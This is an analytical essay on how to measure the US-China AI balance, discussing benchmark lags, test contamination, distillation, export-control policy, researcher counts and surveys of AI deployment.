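When closed models can do one-hour tasks, open models can do tasks of about 34 minutes. When closed models reach 12 hours, open models reach about seven. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 26 minutes to five hours. At that point, a company with a two-hour job could use either model, but one with a ten-hour job would need the closed one. The choice between ratios and differences also affected estimates of throw-weight after a first strike.

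### What the scores leave out

All of these figures cover only models that testers can access. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners. The lag between releases can also differ from the lag between laboratories, because companies may hold models back for different lengths of time, and outsiders rarely know how long. If American companies held their best models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, a six-month lag between releases would mean a ten-month lag between laboratories. If both held models back for five months, the lag between laboratories would also be six months.

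The result also depends on which American model a Chinese one is compared with. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena. But Claude Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. Beating the previous flagship is evidence that the Chinese lag was short, but the US still led. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) went through the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published and found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12.

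Developers can also train for the tests. If the questions are public, they may end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model's score will then overstate its ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private tests with nine public ones and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. This probably explains part of the difference between DeepSeek's results and those of CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any scores and included two that were not public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek was a long way behind on both.

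I would not put the whole difference down to training on the tests, though.

Private tests may be harder, or cover skills that Chinese developers have worked on less. American companies face similar suspicions. Stanford HAI notes that critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 to do well on leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

A score also doesn't show where an ability came from. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were close to the frontier, but that much of their apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The main method is distillation. A model that learned to find software flaws from an American model can still find them. The origin of an ability matters more for forecasts, because a company that mainly copies will have trouble overtaking the company it copies from.

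### One small gap, two policies

During the Cold War, American hawks and doves preferred different measures. In AI, people who want opposite policies can cite the same small gap.

Chinese commentators mostly present the shrinking American lead as an achievement. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told an interviewer that Chinese models were "broadly comparable" with foreign ones in basic capabilities, according to China Daily. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a news article, said in its headline that the American lead over China in AI had fallen to 3 percent, the "lowest in history". Further down, it mentioned that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. 凤凰网科技 repeated Bloomberg's remark that Chinese progress was making people doubt whether American export limits worked.

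American officials more often talk in months. Axios reported that they had taken comfort from estimates of six to twelve.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also treats Chinese labs as close. It says they are "not far behind" in model intelligence and puts the American lead at several months or more. But it concludes that the United States should tighten its controls. The argument goes like this:

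1. Compute is the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and Chinese labs have plenty of talent but too few chips.
2. They have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
3. If the United States and its allies close off these routes, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.
4. Such a lead would let democracies set the rules for AI, ease the pressure on companies to skip safety precautions, and improve the chances of productive talks with China.

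Anthropic therefore asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more money for enforcement, and action against distillation. It competes with Chinese developers and would gain from all of these measures. That is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

The size of the gap doesn't by itself support either policy. Chinese labs could be close behind despite the controls because chips matter less than Americans think, or because chips matter a great deal but the controls leak. A large gap could mean that the controls were working or that China would have been behind anyway. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how long the lag would be if the controls were strictly enforced, and no test of existing models can measure that.

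Anthropic offers other evidence for its first two steps. Executives at Chinese labs complain about the shortage of chips, and one at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American ones "huge, really huge". Executives have a reason to blame their suppliers when their models are behind, but there is also evidence of smuggling. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and people probably wouldn't go to this trouble if the chips made little difference.

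The third step is weaker. The longest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would roughly match or far exceed it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could produce a lag of up to nine months. That would be longer than most current estimates but still short of Anthropic's target.

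The American rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, restricts one of the routes that Anthropic wanted closed, so it allows a partial check of the paper's argument. If the paper is right and officials enforce the rule, the lag should grow during 2027. But the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differed by six months, so anyone could find growth or shrinkage by switching tests. Analysts would have to choose the tests now, preferably private ones, and record the gap in ability as well as the lag. Even then, better Chinese chips or a delayed American release could change the lag.

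The last step depends more on politics than on any measure of models. A long lead might make China more willing to negotiate about safety, as Anthropic expects, but the nuclear precedent is not encouraging. The United States was far ahead on every simple count in the mid-1960s, yet the SALT talks opened only in 1969, when the Soviet Union had almost as many ICBMs.

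## Talent and deployment as measures of the AI balance

In arguing for tighter controls, Anthropic assumed that Chinese labs have plenty of talent. Counts of researchers mostly support this, but they differ on whether China or the United States has more, partly because people can train in one country and work in another. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then worked at Microsoft's laboratory in the same city, where he helped write what is now the century's most cited research paper. He now has posts at MIT and Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese news article *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). He counts as Chinese if researchers are classified by where they trained and as American if they are classified by where they work now, though he helped write the paper in China for an American company.

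### Where researchers train and where they work

The longest-running tracker follows authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For the 2025 conference, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 57 percent | 13 percent |
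| Work there (2025) | 41 percent | 34 percent |
| Worked there (2022) | 27 percent | 46 percent |
| Stayed to work, of those who took their first degree there | 69 percent | 89 percent |
| Net gain or loss of researchers | −1,729 | +2,145 |

China has a wide lead by where people trained and a narrow one by where they work, while the United States is better at keeping and attracting people. The last row seems to describe moves over whole careers rather than migration during 2025, because it nearly equals the difference between the first two rows for a sample of this size.

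The table also shows where each country gets its researchers. Of all the researchers counted, 57 percent took their first degree in China, and 69 percent of those work there. They account for 39 of the 41 percent who work in China. In the United States, only about 12 of the 34 percent who work there took their first degree in the country. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that special visas and research grants had not brought many foreign researchers to China. The United States therefore has more to lose if foreign researchers stop coming.

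Carnegie defines a researcher's origin by the country of their first degree rather than their place of birth. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American.

China's 7-point lead by workplace is small enough that it could depend on who was sampled. Authors report their own career histories on the conference's submission site (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*), and the study covers only those with full histories. 凤凰网 cites a separate analysis by *The Economist* that put the share of authors who started out in China at 51 percent, 6 points below Carnegie's figure. An error of that size in the workplace figures could remove most of China's lead.

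Counts of conference authors also miss people who don't publish. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) noted that American companies have pulled back from sharing their best research. Google was the top workplace in Carnegie's 2022 ranking, and Peking University was top in 2025. Google may have lost the top spot partly because its researchers are publishing less.

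Still, Chinese companies can build strong teams without American training. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned to China.

Wider counts contradict each other. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. But Stanford HAI finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. Stanford's count includes developers as well as researchers, which probably explains much of the conflict. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that AI also needs engineers to build experiments, data centres and products. A list of conference authors will miss many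 of them.

### The fall in arrivals

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. (Its summary, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), calls them "AI scholars", which sounds like a narrower group.) For every 100 people who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived in the next-to-last year and 11 in the last, so about half of the decline happened in a single year. Career records often miss recent moves until people update their profiles or publish from a new address, so some of that drop could disappear as the records are updated.

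The 89 percent fall is in the number of researchers arriving each year, not the number in the country. More were still entering the United States than leaving it, according to Fortune (2026). Carnegie can therefore show a large American gain over whole careers while Stanford shows a steep fall in new arrivals.

The total will change slowly if people who have already come stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited a sample of 675 NeurIPS authors from 2019 to see whether the Chinese researchers among them had gone home. They concluded that American strength in AI was enduring and built on Chinese talent.

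### What head counts miss

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but counts of people leave them out. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on a country's compute.

Suppose China has 41 top researchers and the United States has 34, but the United States has nine times as much compute, and each country's AI systems do research in proportion to its compute. If the Chinese systems do the work of one researcher, the American ones do the work of nine. The totals are then 42 for China and 43 for the United States. China therefore loses the lead its larger number of researchers gave it once AI does about 2 percent of its research.

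This assumes that AI systems and people are interchangeable, and they may not be. If AI does the routine work but people still have to choose which experiments to run, the best researchers become more valuable. ARI similarly argues that companies may need fewer junior engineers but compete harder for rare talent. A head count would then mislead in a different way, by giving a brilliant researcher the same weight as an average one.

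### Four kinds of deployment

To compare how much each country uses AI, CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects several surveys and a count of factory robots. China Innovation Watch (2026) reports on an official Chinese survey of internet users, and Cheng (2026), in *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy*, gives shares of downloads. Their figures are:

| Measure | United States | China |
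|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3 percent | 15.4 percent |
| People using generative AI (official Chinese survey, December 2025) | 54.6 percent | 42.8 percent |
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 65 percent | 83 percent |
| AI use in a business survey (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57 percent (North America) | 56 percent (Greater China) |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |
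| Share of worldwide downloads of open-weight models | 15.8 percent | 17.1 percent |

The United States leads on both measures of public use, but the Chinese figure is nearly three times as high in one as in the other. Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, according to InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Microsoft may have limited data on the use of Chinese apps, while a survey may count people who tried a chatbot only once. Microsoft's newer figure for the United States, for the second quarter of 2026, is 33.0 percent, which ranks the country only 21st in the world, as IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reported.

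CSIS calculates from Microsoft's 2025 figures that AI has about 58 million working-age users in the United States and 150 million in China, which puts China ahead in number of users even though the United States leads in percentage. The percentage is better for judging how far AI has spread through a society, but the number of users matters more to a company that wants to sell to them or collect their data.

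The surveys of firms are older and harder to compare. SAS, a software company, put China well ahead in using generative AI but the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing it. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found almost no difference between the two countries. The surveys' main weakness is that "using" AI can mean anything from a trial in one office to a system that runs a factory. China Innovation Watch cites an estimate that AI's penetration of Chinese industry rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in a year. The estimate probably includes a lot of light use, because so many factories are unlikely to have changed how they work that quickly.

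Robots are easier to define, and China has about five times as many in its factories as the United States. But it also has about four times as many people. China has roughly 1.4 factory robots for every thousand people and the United States has 1.1, a lead of less than 1.3 to 1. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement also counts as much as a robot that uses AI to handle unfamiliar objects. The total is therefore a better measure of the size of Chinese manufacturing than of its use of AI.

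The download shares come from a study by MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and cover about a year. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one person may download a model and never run it while another serves it to millions. Cheng reports that two Chinese models made up nearly 30 percent of the worldwide use of open models, far above China's 17.1 percent of downloads. More importantly, download counts omit most of the best American models, because their owners sell access over the internet instead of offering them for download. China could therefore lead in downloads while the United States leads in total use.

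### Chinese models on American chips

Bresnick and two co-authors argued in November 2026 that the use of Chinese models in American-owned data centres is a paradox for the US government, which wants American companies to dominate both chips and models. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. But American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks sell access to Chinese models worldwide, and at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Exporting more American chips therefore gives Chinese models more places to run.

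Bresnick and his co-authors say this brings Chinese developers revenue as well as influence. The revenue may be small in some cases, since open-weight models are free.

A measure of deployment makes most sense if it credits the use of a model to the country where the user is. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, according to Chan, and the gain in productivity goes to an American company. A count of whose models people choose would credit this use to China, while a count of compute would credit it to the United States. If a Brazilian bank ran Qwen on Amazon's servers, Brazil would get most of the economic benefit, so neither the United States nor China should count that use as its own deployment.

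Measures of deployment don't show who controls a model. The US government could order Amazon to stop hosting a Chinese model, but neither it nor the Chinese government could recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Is China running a different race?

Chan argues that China's leaders mainly want to spread useful AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He says Chinese companies concentrate on making models cheap to run, getting people to adopt them, and putting AI into robots and vehicles. One way to make a model cheaper to run is to use only part of it for each word it writes, which saves computation. China Innovation Watch puts the cost of running DeepSeek V3.2 at about a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.4's.

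*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how cheap open models could attract users whose work on them leads to better versions, which attract more users. Developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), participants said the United States led in software and agents and China led in physical AI.

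There is some evidence that the two industries differ. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, summarises a RAND study of AI developers in both countries. American firms were more concentrated in software, health care and science, and Chinese firms in robotics, driving and manufacturing. But only about a fifth of the firms in each country were developing foundation models, the general models that others build on. Most firms in both countries were making products for particular tasks, so "America builds AGI while China builds applications" describes a few famous labs better than it describes the two industries. (The study counts firms, so a start-up weighs as much as Google.)

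Chan also admits that China's priorities partly result from having too few chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI too, so China might join the American race if it could get the compute.

Pursuing a different aim also does not prove that a country is achieving it. CSIS doubts that China has a general advantage in spreading AI, given how much the surveys disagree.

The main reply to Chan's view is that a country can later turn a lead in frontier models into deployment. Asia Times argues that adoption is "adoption of something", which somebody still has to invent. The United States also has far more compute to run its models on.

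The strength of this reply depends on how long installation takes. Suppose an American lab releases a model that can run a factory, and American firms need 24 months to install it. A Chinese lab matches the model six months later, and Chinese firms need 12 months. The Chinese factories are ready 18 months after the American release, six months before the American ones, even though China was behind in models. If installation took only one month in both countries, the United States would stay six months ahead.

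The reply is therefore strongest for programming, research and office work, where a company can start using a better model almost at once. It is weaker for factories, which need machines and people to install them. Chan thinks American robotics firms may struggle to match Chinese production even where the American firms have better AI.

Chinese media have an obvious reason to prefer measures of deployment. The headline of *61% vs. 26%* (Tian 2026), an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, presents those two percentages as the key to "the real US-China AI divide". Readers can't tell from the headline what the percentages measure or which country has which. The surveys above put Chinese adoption anywhere from 15 to 83 percent depending on the question, so a gap of 35 points isn't decisive on its own. Two percentages can support a claim about the balance only if they come from the same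 question, asked of similar people at about the same time. Even then, the claim would be limited to what that question covers and wouldn't extend to AI as a whole.

### Adding inputs or taking the weakest

An overall measure of the AI balance has to combine talent with compute and other inputs. The usual method is to score each input and add up the scores, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. Somebody also has to choose the weights, as with the nuclear measures.

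ARI uses a different rule, that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". The inputs it considers are compute, energy, data and talent. Chips are useless without electricity, for example, and a data centre cannot train a model without data.

The two rules can name different leaders. Suppose we measure each input by how many data centres it could support:

| | Country A | Country B |
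|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 | 40 |
| Electricity | 30 | 50 |
| Engineers | 60 | 45 |
| Sum | 180 | 135 |
| Weakest input | 30 | 40 |

Country A leads by a third if we add the inputs up. But it has electricity for only 30 data centres, so its chips for another 60 sit idle, while Country B can run 40 data centres. The rules also differ on what would help Country A. More chips would raise its sum as much as more electricity would, but they would not improve its score under the weakest-input rule. Electricity for another 15 data centres would put it ahead of Country B under that rule.

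The weakest-input rule is clearly better for chips and electricity, since a data centre needs both. It works less well where one input can partly replace another. Chinese labs have partly made up for their chip shortage with more efficient models, and Huawei links many weaker chips into large systems that use more power, which suits a country with plenty of electricity. Countries can also get what they lack from abroad, as the United States does with researchers and China with rented chips.

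ARI does not score the two countries, but its rule probably favours the United States for now. China's weakest input is compute, where it is behind by perhaps 9 to 1. The United States has no comparable shortage, but it could develop one in electricity. Chan cites a forecast that data centres' demand will more than double between 2024 and 2030, reaching about 9 percent of American electricity use, while China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone. If American companies can't get power for their new chips, counting those chips will overstate what the United States can do with them.
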